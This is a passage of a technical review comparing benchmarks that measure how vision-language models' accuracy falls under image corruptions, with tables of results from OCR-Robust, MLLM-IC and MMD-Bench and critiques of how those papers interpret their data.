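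Each type of alteration has four strengths, so every question has 20 altered images, 20 altered wordings and 400 combinations of the two. Two annotators checked 300 altered questions and found that all kept their meaning. The 1,500 questions come from three VQA datasets. Four open models answered every version, producing about 2.6 million answers. A smaller language model graded the answers that did not exactly match a reference answer.

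| Model | Clean accuracy | One change | Two changes | Questions passing all single tests | Of these, failing some combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 41.3% | 40.0% | 38.6% | 145 | 61.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 69.1% | 67.9% | 66.6% | 550 | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 71.5% | 69.4% | 67.3% | 540 | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 75.6% | 74.3% | 73.0% | 658 | 25.8% |

On average, the accuracy losses add up. Qwen3-VL loses 1.3 points from one corruption and 2.6 from two, and the loss also roughly doubles for the other models. One could therefore predict average accuracy under these combinations well from the single-corruption tests. This may not hold for heavier corruption, since the strongest noise tested has a standard deviation of 30 on a 0 to 255 scale, about severity 2 in ImageNet-C.

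Tests of single changes predict results on individual questions much less well. Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly on the clean version and under all 40 single changes, but it got 155 of them (28.7%) wrong under at least one combination. In one case, it correctly answered "Black" with slight blur and with a few confused characters in the question, but answered "Brown" when the two were combined.

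The 28.7% figure needs careful interpretation because each question had 400 chances to fail. Across all combinations for these 540 questions, only 0.5% of the answers were wrong. These errors cluster on certain questions, with about seven per affected question, whereas randomly distributed errors would have affected about 87% of the questions. The model was probably already close to a different answer on the affected questions. Two changes to the image might also have made it fail on them, so the result doesn't show that combining image and text has a special effect.

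Chance and grading errors explain only a small part of the failures. When Wan and Wang reran the cases the two Qwen models had failed, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of comparable correct answers became wrong. They also reviewed 71 failures by hand and confirmed 57 after settling disputes about synonyms, reference answers and format.

Testing only the strongest combinations misses some failures. Of the questions that also passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL failed at some other strength. One reason is that the software makes new random choices at each strength, so the strongest version doesn't contain the weaker ones. A stronger typing change may alter different words, and the brightness may go up at one strength and down at the next.

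Wan and Wang found these failures more efficiently by first testing the combinations that most often caused other models to fail. With 25 tests per question, this approach found about 80% of the affected questions for the Qwen models, compared with 65 to 68% when they started with the strongest combinations. Blur with neighbouring-key errors was the riskiest pair for both Qwen models, but only 4.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's answers and 2.4% of Qwen3-VL's failed under this pair after passing with each change alone.

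### Predicting which images will cause errors (the M-VQA challenge)

The Machine-oriented Visual Media Quality Assessment (M-VQA) challenge, one of ACM Multimedia's 2026 Grand Challenges, is a competition to build software that recognises pictures a model is likely to misread. A robot or an app could use such software to decide when to take another picture. Chunyi Li, R-Bench's first author, is one of the challenge's advisers.

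According to the official page of the M-VQA Challenge (*Machine-oriented Visual Media Quality Assessment*), entrants predict how well vision-language models will do on each distorted image. They don't answer questions about the images, despite the "VQA" in the name. In the first track they predict the models' accuracy, and in the second the ratio of the models' score on the distorted image to their score on the clean one. The organisers rank entries by how well the predictions correlate with the actual scores of 12 models. The ten best teams go on to a third track, where they predict whether real robots will succeed at a task.

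The dataset has 400 original images and 30 distortion types. Each original has one distorted copy per type, for a total of 12,000 distorted images. Each copy has only one of five severity levels, because covering all five would have required 60,000 images. As in R-Bench, distortions are not combined, and the severity levels are spread across different images.

Earlier work by Li, Tian and colleagues suggests that the challenge will be hardest on mild distortions. They trained existing image-quality measures to predict how much distortion changes the outputs of 30 vision models. The best rank correlation was 0.83 on their full test set, which they call severe distortion, but only 0.54 on the mild subset. The organisers planned to announce the results on 10 June 2026, but no ranking appears to be public.

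The five severity levels are numbered 4 to 8, and the organisers don't explain why. The numbering probably comes from the older data that they recommend for extra training. The Machine Preference Database of Li, Tian and colleagues numbers its levels 1 to 5. So does its counterpart for robots, from *Image Quality Assessment for Embodied AI* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which has the same number of distortion types. A footnote on the first database compares its level 1 to level 4 of KADID-10K, a collection of distorted images for studying how people judge quality. Continuing KADID-10K's scale from there would turn levels 1 to 5 into 4 to 8. If that is the reason, the mildest images in the challenge are about as distorted as those at the second-strongest level in KADID-10K.

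## Questions about text in images compared with questions about scenes

Two studies of LLaVA-1.5 differ on whether corruption does more harm to questions about text or to questions about scenes. Blur can make the route number on a bus unreadable while leaving the bus itself recognisable, and Parikh and colleagues found that it cut the model's score for reading text by 60% but hardly changed its score on illustrated science questions. Usama, Asim and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions*, tested the model on far more corruptions, and most of their results show more harm to questions about scenes.

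### LLaVA-1.5 on TextVQA and GQA

Usama and colleagues took 5,000 questions from TextVQA, whose questions are about text in photographs ("What is the year on the calendar?"), and 12,578 from GQA, whose questions are about objects and how they relate ("Is it overcast?"). They applied the 15 main ImageNet-C corruptions and the four extra ones at all five severity levels. On clean images, LLaVA-1.5 scored 57.5% on TextVQA and 62.5% on GQA.

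They graph the accuracy at every level and quote some of the values, many of them rounded. The drops below are calculated from the quoted values.

| Corruption | TextVQA, severity 1 | TextVQA, severity 5 | Drop from clean (points) | GQA, severity 1 | GQA, severity 5 | Drop from clean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 51% | 45% | 12.5 | 51% | 45% | 17.5 |
| Zoom blur | 49% | 45% | 12.5 | – | just over 51% | about 11 |
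| Elastic deformation | – | 51.6% | 5.9 | 58.4% | 49.3% | 13.2 |
| Glass blur | – | 56% | 1.5 | 58% | just under 50% | about 13 |
| Gaussian noise | 57% | 53% | 4.5 | – | under 50% | over 12.5 |
| Impulse noise | – | 53% | 4.5 | – | 50% | 12.5 |
| Contrast | 57.4% | 51.6% | 5.9 | 59% | 52.7% | 9.8 |
| Motion blur | – | 51–52% | about 6 | – | 53% | 9.5 |
| Frost | – | 53% | 4.5 | – | 53% | 9.5 |
| Speckle noise | – | 54% | 3.5 | – | just over 54% | about 8 |

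Zoom blur is the only one of the ten corruptions that lowers scores more on questions about text than on questions about scenes. With this many questions, the sampling error on each score is well under one point, so chance can't explain the pattern.

The paper's summary doesn't match these values. It lists defocus and glass blur as the worst corruptions for TextVQA, but glass blur was the mildest blur on that dataset. It describes contrast as barely affecting GQA but noticeably affecting TextVQA, although accuracy fell by 6.3 points on GQA and 5.8 on TextVQA between severities 1 and 5. Frost, which the abstract singles out for GQA, is the worst of the weather effects but does less harm than pixelation or elastic deformation. Later work has repeated the summary, so the original values are worth checking.

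### Whether fine detail explains the difference

Usama and colleagues explain their results by spatial frequency. An image can be thought of as a sum of striped patterns, from broad ones (low frequency) to very narrow ones (high frequency). Letters depend on the narrow ones, while the outline of a bus survives in the broad ones. Blur removes the narrow ones first. A Gaussian blur with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the contrast of stripes that repeat every $T$ pixels by

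$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/T^2}$$

After a Gaussian blur with $\sigma = 2$ pixels, pen strokes that repeat every 4 pixels keep 0.7% of their contrast, while a shape on a scale of 40 pixels keeps 95%. Usama and colleagues add that the attention layers in LLaVA's image encoder work as weighted averages, so the encoder itself favours broad patterns.

The formula is sound, but the results don't support the explanation well. If blur mainly destroyed letters, TextVQA should have lost more than GQA under every blur, but it lost less under glass and motion blur. Usama and colleagues argue that text survived glass blur because the blur preserves coarse structure, and that scenes suffered because it weakens the middle frequencies needed to recognize objects. They could have explained the opposite result just as easily. They also say that elastic deformation hardly alters the frequencies within a region,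 yet it was among the worst corruptions for GQA.

They didn't test this directly by filtering out individual frequency bands. Such a test would also have to separate large lettering from small, because a shop sign that fills half the picture is itself a coarse shape.

Image size may explain part of the pattern, since zoom blur grows with image size and glass blur doesn't. If the TextVQA photographs are larger than the GQA ones, glass blur, but not zoom blur, should damage them less, which roughly matches the results.

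A more serious possibility is that the model didn't have to read the corrupted text at all. In Hugging Face's *LLaVA / scripts /v1_5 /eval /textvqa.sh*, a copy of LLaVA-1.5's script for TextVQA, the question file's name ends in "ocr" (optical character recognition). The matching scoring code, Hugging Face's *eval textvqa*, has a special case for prompts that include "Reference OCR token". So the standard test apparently supplies words that other software has already read from the photograph. Usama and colleagues don't say which prompt they used, but if they used that file unchanged, corruption damaged the picture and left those words intact in the prompt. Running TextVQA with a blank image and the same prompts would show how much of the 57.5% came from the words alone.

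Pixelation at severity 1 already lowers GQA accuracy by 11.5 points, whereas Ishmam and colleagues found no loss for LLaVA-7B on VQAv2 at the same severity. The datasets differ, but a gap this large suggests that the two groups processed the images differently.

All this evidence comes from one 2023 model, and some of the weaknesses may be specific to it. *Response Wide Shut?* traced how well information about corrupted images survives at each stage of processing. In LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NEXT, the weak point was the connector between the image encoder and the language model, while the more elaborate connectors of the BLIP family performed better. The pattern that Usama and colleagues attribute to transformer encoders in general might therefore come partly from LLaVA's simple connector.

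Mireku, Attah-Anyen and colleagues later compared small models on both datasets in *Do Safety-Aligned Vision-Language Models Degrade Differently Under Common Image Corruptions?*, but they used only 10 to 50 questions per dataset, too few to settle the matter. One model's GQA score rose from 20% to 30% to 50% as defocus blur got stronger, which is almost certainly noise.

### From 18 corruptions to five

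*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) presents OCR-Robust, a benchmark of 812 questions that require a model to read text and then reason about it. The first part, OCR1.0, has 482 questions on documents, receipts, handwriting, mathematics and text in scenes. The second, OCR2.0, has 330 on charts, tables and geometry diagrams. OCR-Robust has no ordinary scene questions, so it can't compare text with scenes, but it does compare plain text with text whose position affects its meaning.

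Its developers began with 18 candidate corruptions, which they tried on six models with 100 questions from a single dataset. In this pilot they adjusted each corruption until the images were equally far from the originals by LPIPS, at distances of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. This avoids uneven settings, the likely problem with the shot noise in Ishmam and colleagues' benchmark. (LPIPS compares whole pictures, though, and isn't a measure of legibility. For *CHAOS* (2025), a benchmark for charts, 42 people took part in setting the severity levels.)

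They then rated each candidate on how much it lowered accuracy on average, how well it separated the models, and whether accuracy fell steadily as severity increased. A corruption is discriminative if it lowers some models' accuracy much more than others'. For example, a corruption that lowers some models' accuracy by 5% and others' by 35% is discriminative, while one that lowers every model's accuracy by about 20% is useless for ranking them, even if both lower accuracy by 20% on average.

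A procedure that picked corruptions one at a time chose these five:

| Corruption | What it does | Low, medium and high severity |
|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | displaces pixels at random, then blurs | radius of 2, 2.5 and 3 pixels |
| Colour shift | moves the red, green and blue layers apart | 3, 4 and 5 pixels |
| Elastic transform | warps the page smoothly | strength 10, 15 and 20 |
| Motion blur | smears along a line | length of 5, 6 and 7 pixels |
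| Snow | overlays semi-transparent flakes | intensity 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 |

These settings are mild by ImageNet-C standards. The fixed values approximate the pilot's LPIPS distances, which were at most 0.20, whereas Qiu and colleagues measured 0.70 for glass blur at severity 5.

To see whether the choice of corruptions depended on the particular questions, the developers repeated the selection 1,000 times, randomly redrawing the 100 pilot questions each time. Elastic transform was selected 98.4% of the time, snow and glass blur about 86% each, and motion blur 72.2%. Colour shift was selected only 44.2% of the time, so more than half of the redraws left it out. Every repeat used the same six models, so this check doesn't show whether other models would have changed the selection.

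### Three measures of retention

With five corruptions at three levels, each model has 15 accuracies $A_{c,s}$ besides its clean accuracy $A_0$. Relative corruption retention (RCR) is the average share of clean accuracy that survives, and worst-case retention (WCR) is the share that survives in the worst of the 15 conditions:

$$\mathrm{RCR} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c,s}\frac{A_{c,s}}{A_0}, \qquad \mathrm{WCR} = \min_{c,s}\frac{A_{c,s}}{A_0}$$

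RCR is thus 1 minus the average relative drop. The Corruption Robustness Index (CRI) combines the two with clean accuracy, and the published scores fit a geometric mean:

$$\mathrm{CRI} = \left(A_0 \cdot \mathrm{RCR}\cdot \mathrm{WCR}\right)^{1/3}$$

For GPT-5.2 on OCR1.0, this is $(0.747 \times 0.911 \times 0.799)^{1/3} = 0.816$.

Despite its name, the index depends heavily on clean accuracy, which varies much more between models than retention does. GPT-5.1 is more robust than GPT-5.2 on OCR1.0. It keeps 98.6% of its accuracy, and 88.2% in the worst case, while GPT-5.2 keeps 91.1% and 79.9%. GPT-5.2 still has the better CRI, 0.816 against 0.808, because its clean accuracy is 74.7%, compared with 60.6% for GPT-5.1. This also makes GPT-5.2 the better choice for reading receipts.

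### Results for the 18 systems

The test covered four proprietary models, 12 open ones and two pipelines, in which PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 first turns the picture into text and a language model then answers from the text alone. These are 11 of the 18:

| System | OCR1.0 clean | RCR | WCR | CRI | OCR2.0 clean | RCR | WCR | CRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 79.1% | 0.998 | 0.932 | 0.902 | 69.7% | 0.977 | 0.870 | 0.840 |
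| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7% | 0.986 | 0.920 | 0.901 | 71.5% | 0.980 | 0.860 | 0.845 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7% | 0.911 | 0.799 | 0.816 | 71.8% | 0.876 | 0.717 | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.6% | 0.986 | 0.882 | 0.808 | 49.7% | 0.931 | 0.762 | 0.706 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B Thinking | 79.7% | 0.961 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 78.2% | 0.892 | 0.624 | 0.758 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B Instruct | 54.2% | 0.903 | 0.770 | 0.722 | 49.4% | 0.921 | 0.632 | 0.660 |
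| InternVL3.5 38B | 62.9% | 0.933 | 0.794 | 0.775 | 61.5% | 0.941 | 0.650 | 0.722 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 55.8% | 0.939 | 0.838 | 0.760 | 55.5% | 0.912 | 0.738 | 0.720 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 67.8% | 0.939 | 0.867 | 0.821 | 59.7% | 0.866 | 0.711 | 0.716 |
| PaddleOCR + Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 65.2% | 0.938 | 0.796 | 0.787 | 48.8% | 0.910 | 0.665 | 0.666 |
| PaddleOCR + GPT-5.1 | 52.9% | 0.902 | 0.753 | 0.711 | 26.4% | 0.982 | 0.805 | 0.593 |

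The average relative drop over all 18 systems is 5.9% on OCR1.0 and 8.6% on OCR2.0. The gap is wider in the worst cases, where the average losses are 17% and 31%. Charts, tables and diagrams seem more fragile than plain text, as *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* concludes, but four of the 18 systems keep a larger share of their accuracy on OCR2.0. In *ChartR*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models and also found sharp drops when they altered charts.

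Colour shift causes much of the gap between the two parts. It might ruin a chart because a thin black line on white splits into cyan, magenta and yellow lines when the three colour layers move apart, and a reader can no longer match it to the legend. Colour shift was nearly left out of the benchmark, and without it charts might have looked much less fragile.

The paper reports that closed models lead in robustness, which is true of the two Gemini versions but not of GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 has the third-lowest average retention of the 18 models on both parts, but the CRI doesn't show this because its accuracy on clean images is high.

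Reasoning before answering helps accuracy much more than it helps retention. On OCR2.0, the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL 8B has a worst-case accuracy of 48.8%, compared with 31.2% for the Instruct version, although the two keep similar shares of their clean accuracy (62.4% and 63.2%). The Thinking version is therefore the better choice of the two for damaged charts. Similarly, asking the Instruct version to reason step by step raised its clean accuracy by 27 points but slightly lowered its WCR, to 0.594.

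The evidence on the effect of model size is weak. InternVL3.5 14B has a better WCR than the 38B version on both parts, but the 38B version has better average retention on OCR2.0. WCR is also an unstable statistic because it is the minimum over 15 conditions, so a single condition determines it. The 95% interval for the 38B model's WCR on OCR1.0 runs from 0.724 to 0.862, which includes the 14B model's 0.838.

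The pipelines give a better-controlled comparison because the same language model appears with and without PaddleOCR. On OCR1.0, Gemini 3 Flash Thinking loses 0.2% of its accuracy under corruption when it sees the image and 6.2% when it gets only PaddleOCR's text. Its clean accuracy is also 14 points lower with PaddleOCR's text. If the first stage misreads a word, the second cannot recover it, much as Michaelis and colleagues found for object detectors. The comparison covers only one text-recognition system, but *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* also reports that such pipelines do worse on realistic industrial documents than their text-recognition scores suggest.

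PaddleOCR with GPT-5.1 has the highest retention on OCR2.0, at 98.2%, which seems to contradict this. But it answers only 26.4% of the clean questions correctly, so it has little accuracy to lose. GPT-5.4, a model outside the ranking, got about 17% of the benchmark's questions right with no image. If this system would score about the same without images, the images add only about 9 points, and RCR would still be about 0.64 even if corruption removed that whole gain.

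A small test applied combined corruptions to OCR1.0 at medium severity, using GPT-5.1. Pixelation and snow together lowered accuracy by 12.7 points, almost twice the sum of their separate losses, while most other pairs came closer to the sum. When Wan and Wang combined image and question changes, the losses were also roughly the sum of the separate ones. Most of the differences in the GPT-5.1 test are too small to interpret, since the model's clean accuracy alone was one point higher than in the main test.

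### What choosing discriminative corruptions costs

Selecting five corruptions saves a lot of computing. Each system answers 812 questions in 16 versions, about 13,000 in total, compared with about 45,000 for all 18 corruptions at three levels. This is sensible for ranking models, because a corruption that doesn't lower any model's performance can't be used to determine which models are more robust.

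But the same choice makes the average drop a poor estimate of what users lose. A corruption can only separate models if it does substantial harm to some of them, and the selection also rewarded harm directly. In the pilot, the five chosen corruptions lowered accuracy by about 30% on average, compared with 18% for all 18 candidates. The 13 rejected ones must therefore have averaged about 13%. (*Response Wide Shut?* has the same bias, having picked corruptions that affect models more, and Bench-C applies a similar idea to the test questions.)

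To estimate everyday loss, one would weight the relative drop $d_c$ under each corruption by the share $p_c$ of real pictures that have it:

$$L = \sum_c p_c\, d_c$$

If 90% of a user's pictures had a flaw that lowers performance by 5% and the other 10% had one that lowers it by 30%, the average loss would be 7.5%. A benchmark that included only the second flaw would show a 30% loss.

The weights matter a lot for documents. People photograph receipts in dim light, at a slight angle or with a reflection on the paper, but these flaws were rare in the repeated selections, with glare appearing in 6.9% of them, rotation in 2.2% and darkening in none. JPEG compression wasn't a candidate. The final five include snow, which people rarely encounter when reading documents.

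The chosen corruptions also do not remain discriminative for every model. The combination test results imply that glass blur and elastic transform, at medium severity, did not lower GPT-5.1's score on OCR1.0. Pixelation, which none of the repeated selections included, lowered it by about 2.7 points.

The 5.9% and 8.6% drops could be too high or too low for everyday pictures. The choice of corruptions biases them upward, the mild settings bias them downward, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. Both drops are far below the pilot's 30%. Picking the most harmful of 18 noisy results would exaggerate the harm a little, but most of the gap probably comes from differences in models, questions and corruption strengths.

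## Many corruptions crossed with many abilities (MLLM-IC and MMD-Bench)

OCR-Robust narrowed 18 candidate corruptions to five, whereas MLLM-IC has 40 corruption types. MLLM-IC also scores 34 abilities separately, so users can look up how well a model recognises, say, a person in a blurred picture. Qiu, Kan and colleagues presented it at ICCV, a computer-vision conference, in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (2025). (They are not the team of Qiu and Zhu, who compared caption metrics.) MMD-Bench (2026) applies 16 corruption types to six existing benchmarks and tests whether training can make a model more robust.

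### Two lists with three levels each

MLLM-IC sorts its corruptions by how they act on the picture. Qiu, Kan and colleagues define the levels in a supplement:

| Level | How the change applies | General types |
|---|---|---|
| Global | one operation for the whole picture | blur, texture change, colour, geometric |
| Regional | differs from one region to the next | compression, shape change, occlusion, weather |
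| Pixel | random and independent for each pixel | noise |

Each of the 40 specific types belongs to one of these nine general types. Qiu, Kan and colleagues put weather in the regional group because they treat snow or rain as a layer that hides parts of the scene, often with some blur. Texture changes include sharpening and edge detection, which, like MMCBench's Canny filter, hardly count as common corruptions.

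The 34 abilities fall into five groups:

- Global context sensing: the atmosphere or general layout of a scene.
- Instance and part recognition: single objects and their parts.
- Spatial perception: positions, orientations and arrangements.
- Knowledge reasoning: conclusions that need outside knowledge.
- Logical reasoning: deductions, predictions and comparisons from what the picture contains.

The questions seem to be multiple-choice, like those in MMBench and SEED-Bench, whose format Qiu, Kan and colleagues plan to follow in an extension. A reduced version, MLLM-IC-mini, has 50 questions for each ability, or 1,700 in all. That is 8.4% of the full set, so the full set must have about 20,000. On eight graphics cards, DeepSeek-VL took 75 hours to run on the full set and 6.3 hours on the reduced version.

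Crossing 40 corruptions with 34 abilities gives 1,360 combinations. In the mini version, each combination has only 50 questions at a given severity, so a score of 60% has a sampling error of about 7 points. The full set has about 600 questions per ability, which reduces the error to 2 points. The mini version is fine for overall averages, but measuring one ability under one corruption requires the full set.

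Each corruption has five severity levels. If a parameter has a fixed range, the levels divide that range. If it has no upper limit, the top level is the strongest setting at which people can still recognise the image, and the other levels divide the range below it. That cap should avoid the hopelessly degraded images at the top of ImageNet-C's scale, but people may recognise a blurred picture as a street without being able to answer a question about its signs. Equal steps in a parameter also don't cause equal damage. Lowering JPEG quality from 90 to 70 is barely visible, while lowering it from 25 to 5 turns the picture into blocks.

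### Drops by corruption group

Qiu, Kan and colleagues tested eleven models released by early 2025: eight older open models, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points, calculated from results on the mini version, which the team describes as consistent with those on the full set.

| | Average of 11 models | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
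|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 65.0% | 66.6% | 78.7% | 70.5% | 79.7% |
| Drop, all corruptions | 4.9 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| Blur | 9.9 | 8.5 | 13.4 | 16.9 | 14.4 |
| Compression | 8.8 | 7.4 | 13.0 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| Texture change | 8.3 | 7.6 | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.7 |
| Noise | 7.0 | 6.4 | 11.8 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Shape change | 5.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 8.1 |
| Occlusion | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 5.1 |
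| Weather | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Colour | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Geometric | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Blur does the most harm and geometric changes the least, though both are in the "global" group, so the top level of the hierarchy is a poor predictor of harm. Weather and occlusion have similar averages, which fits the decision to treat weather as something that covers the scene.

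The more accurate models tend to lose more accuracy when images are corrupted. Gemini and Qwen2.5-VL still give the most correct answers on corrupted images, but their lead over LLaVA-1.5 narrows, possibly because they use finer detail in clean images. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every image to a small square, which leaves less detail for corruption to remove.

GPT-4o drops from fourth place on clean images to eighth on corrupted ones, just behind LLaVA-1.5. This is hard to reconcile with R-Bench, where it ranked first among 20 models. Its accuracy on clean images is also surprisingly low here, about the same as that of TransCore-M, an older open model. Refusals, badly formatted answers or a low-resolution image setting could have lowered its score, and the supplement doesn't rule them out.

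At the other end, MiniGPT-4 scored 27.7% on clean images and 28.3% on corrupted ones. If most questions have four options, its clean score was already close to the 25% expected from guessing, so corruption could hardly lower it. Excluding MiniGPT-4 raises the average drop from 4.9 to 5.5 points.

### Hard abilities and fragile abilities

Under corruption, the models averaged 69.4% on global context, 61.8% on instances and parts, 61.6% on logical reasoning, 53.6% on knowledge and 53.0% on spatial perception. These figures don't include clean-image scores for each ability, so they don't show how much corruption lowered each score. Spatial perception may have scored lowest because corruption especially harms it or because models do poorly on it even with clean images.

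The figures are more useful for comparing models with each other. GPT-4o leads LLaVA-1.5 by 17 points on knowledge reasoning but trails it by 10 on recognising instances and parts, even though their overall scores are almost tied.

Qiu, Kan and colleagues do report losses by ability for one model, DeepSeek-VL, as the percentage of severity-1 accuracy lost by severity 5. Under blur, the model lost 25% on instance and part recognition but 17% on spatial perception. This makes sense, since a blurred picture still shows that one shape is to the left of another. But guessing may account for some of the difference. Suppose accuracy at severity 1 was 72% on instances and 60% on spatial questions (invented figures), and guessing alone would score 25%. The losses would then be 18 and 10.2 points, or 38% and 29% of the margin over guessing, and the two abilities would look more alike. As with the losses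 that Malik and colleagues reported, starting at severity 1 also leaves out any loss from the mildest blur.

### Whether artificial blur resembles real blur

All these results come from artificial corruptions. To check how realistic these are, Qiu, Kan and colleagues took 4,913 sharp images from RealBlur, a dataset that pairs sharp photographs with naturally blurred ones. They added artificial motion blur at severity 2 and used the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to compare the sharp, naturally blurred and artificially blurred sets.

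To calculate FID, a recognition network turns every image into a vector of features, and each set of vectors is summarised by its mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Two sets with means of 3 and 5 and standard deviations of 1 and 2 have an FID of 4 + 1 = 5. Sets with the same mean and covariance have an FID of 0.

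| Sets compared | FID |
|---|---|
| Real blur and artificial blur | 15.9 |
| Sharp and real blur | 22.9 |
| Sharp and artificial blur | 26.8 |

The artificially blurred pictures are closer to the really blurred ones than the sharp pictures are. Qiu, Kan and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a faithful approximation of real ones, but "faithful" is too strong. FID is a squared distance, and the square roots of the three values are 4.0, 4.8 and 5.2, so the three sets form a triangle with sides of fairly similar length. If artificial blur had changed the features in a direction unrelated to real blur, at a right angle to it, the FID between the two blurred sets would have been about 22.9 + 26.8 = 49.7, while a perfect imitation would have brought it close to 0. (This treats the distances as if they lay on flat paper, which is only roughly right.) The measured value is 15.9, so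 artificial blur changes the features in broadly the right direction but leaves a considerable gap. The FID between two batches of real blurred photographs would show how small the value can reasonably get.

Even at severity 2, the artificial blur also moved the pictures slightly further from the sharp ones than real blur did. Levels 3 to 5 are probably stronger than the typical blur in RealBlur, so an average over all five levels may overstate how much blur harms performance on ordinary photographs.

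FID compares sets of images without using the questions, so two sets could be close by FID even though a model fails on different questions in each. A more direct check would be to ask the model the same questions about images with real and artificial blur and compare its answers.

The check covers only motion blur, so it can't support a general claim about synthetic corruption. MLLM-IC adds noise to each pixel independently, whereas a phone smooths and compresses noisy photographs before saving them, which leaves blotches across neighbouring pixels. Real fog hides distant things more than near ones, and real rain leaves wet roads and reflections as well as streaks in the air. Simulated weather did little harm in MLLM-IC, but real weather might do more. Qiu, Kan and colleagues plan to add real photographs from denoising, deblurring and bad-weather datasets, with questions that GPT-4o writes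 and people correct.

### MMD-Bench: 16 corruptions on six benchmarks

Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, built MMD-Bench to test a method of the same name. They applied these 16 corruptions at low, mid and hard severity:

| Category | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Capture | lens blur, lens flare, motion blur, dirty lens, saturation |
| Transmission | JPEG compression, swapped blocks, mean shift, scan lines |
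| Environment | darkness, atmospheric turbulence, Gaussian noise, colour diffusion |
| Post-processing | sharpness change, graffiti, watermark |

The questions come from MMBench (2,974), CV-Bench (2,638), MMStar (1,500), RealWorldQA (764), MMVP (300) and MM-Vet (218). All six were already widely used, so developers can compare a model's clean scores with published ones. MMStar is especially suitable because its questions were checked to make sure they can't be answered without the picture, which keeps the no-image baseline low. Each benchmark counts equally in the average, so one MM-Vet question has almost 14 times the weight of one MMBench question.

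Li and colleagues' R-Bench has clean images, severity levels and categories, though their results don't include accuracy on the clean images. Hao and colleagues justify the new benchmark partly by claiming, incorrectly, that R-Bench lacks all three.

Each question probably had only one corrupted copy per severity level, although according to the description every image has 16 and the published score is the average over all of them. An average over 16 copies of MMVP's 300 questions would usually give a fractional number of correct answers, such as 213.5, but all nine published hard scores for MMVP correspond to whole numbers, such as 71.33% (214 out of 300). The MMStar scores likewise correspond to whole numbers out of 1,500. Unless Hao and colleagues tested the 16 corruption types separately, the score for each type would then come from about 500 questions, and differences of a point or two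 between types may be due to chance.

| Model | Clean, six benchmarks | Hard, six benchmarks | Drop | Hard, with R-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 70.9 | – | 71.16 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | – | 67.8 | – | 68.51 |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 57.8 | – | 58.27 |
| Janus-Pro | – | 48.6 | – | 48.64 |
| Emu3 | – | 48.9 | – | 49.76 |
| Bagel | 66.9 | 59.6 | 7.3 | 60.15 (correct: 59.86) |
| Bagel with text-only reasoning | – | 59.6 | – | 60.02 |
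| CLEAR, first stage | 69.3 | 63.0 | 6.3 | 63.42 |
| CLEAR, both stages | 70.3 | 65.0 | 5.3 | 65.26 |

The last column is the headline average, which covers the six benchmarks and the distorted images from R-Bench. Hao and colleagues' tables give clean averages only for Bagel and CLEAR, so the drop is known only for those two.

Scores fall most at the hard level. The finished CLEAR model scored 70.3 on clean images, 69.4 at low severity, 68.4 at mid and 65.0 at hard. Bagel did worst under motion blur, at 56.4, and best under sharpness changes, at 62.3. Blur is therefore the most harmful type in both MMD-Bench and MLLM-IC.

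### Reasoning in words and repairing the picture

Bagel, Janus-Pro and Emu3 are unified models, which can generate pictures as well as answer questions about them. Hao and colleagues found that unified models don't by themselves use their ability to draw sharp pictures when given a blurred one, although they might be able to.

They first tried having Bagel reason step by step in words before answering. Its average was 60.02, against 60.15 for plain Bagel. The 60.15 is an error, since plain Bagel's seven scores average 59.86, which puts reasoning ahead by 0.16 points. Either way, reasoning barely changed the average, but it raised the MMVP score by 4.7 points and lowered MMBench by 4.3 and RealWorldQA by 4.5.

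Hao and colleagues conclude that reasoning in words can't recover detail that corruption has destroyed. This is plausible, but they don't report how the reasoning version does on clean images. If it also scores 4.5 points lower on clean RealWorldQA images, corruption doesn't explain the loss. In OCR-Robust, reasoning helped Qwen3-VL 8B with both clean and corrupted charts. *VLM-RobustBench* also compares reasoning modes in Qwen3-VL.

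CLEAR trains Bagel to repair the picture when necessary, in two stages:

1. Hao and colleagues corrupted images from a training collection and had Bagel answer questions about them. Where it succeeded, the training example shows a direct answer. Where it failed, the example shows the model noting the damage, generating a restored picture and then answering. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning, and Bagel trained on about 24,000 such examples.
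2. In reinforcement learning on another 24,000 examples, the model tried each question several times and received rewards mainly for correct answers. A smaller reward taught it when a repair was worthwhile.

The model keeps the restored picture as a set of vectors and never turns it into an actual image. This lets the reward for a correct answer influence how the model repairs the picture.

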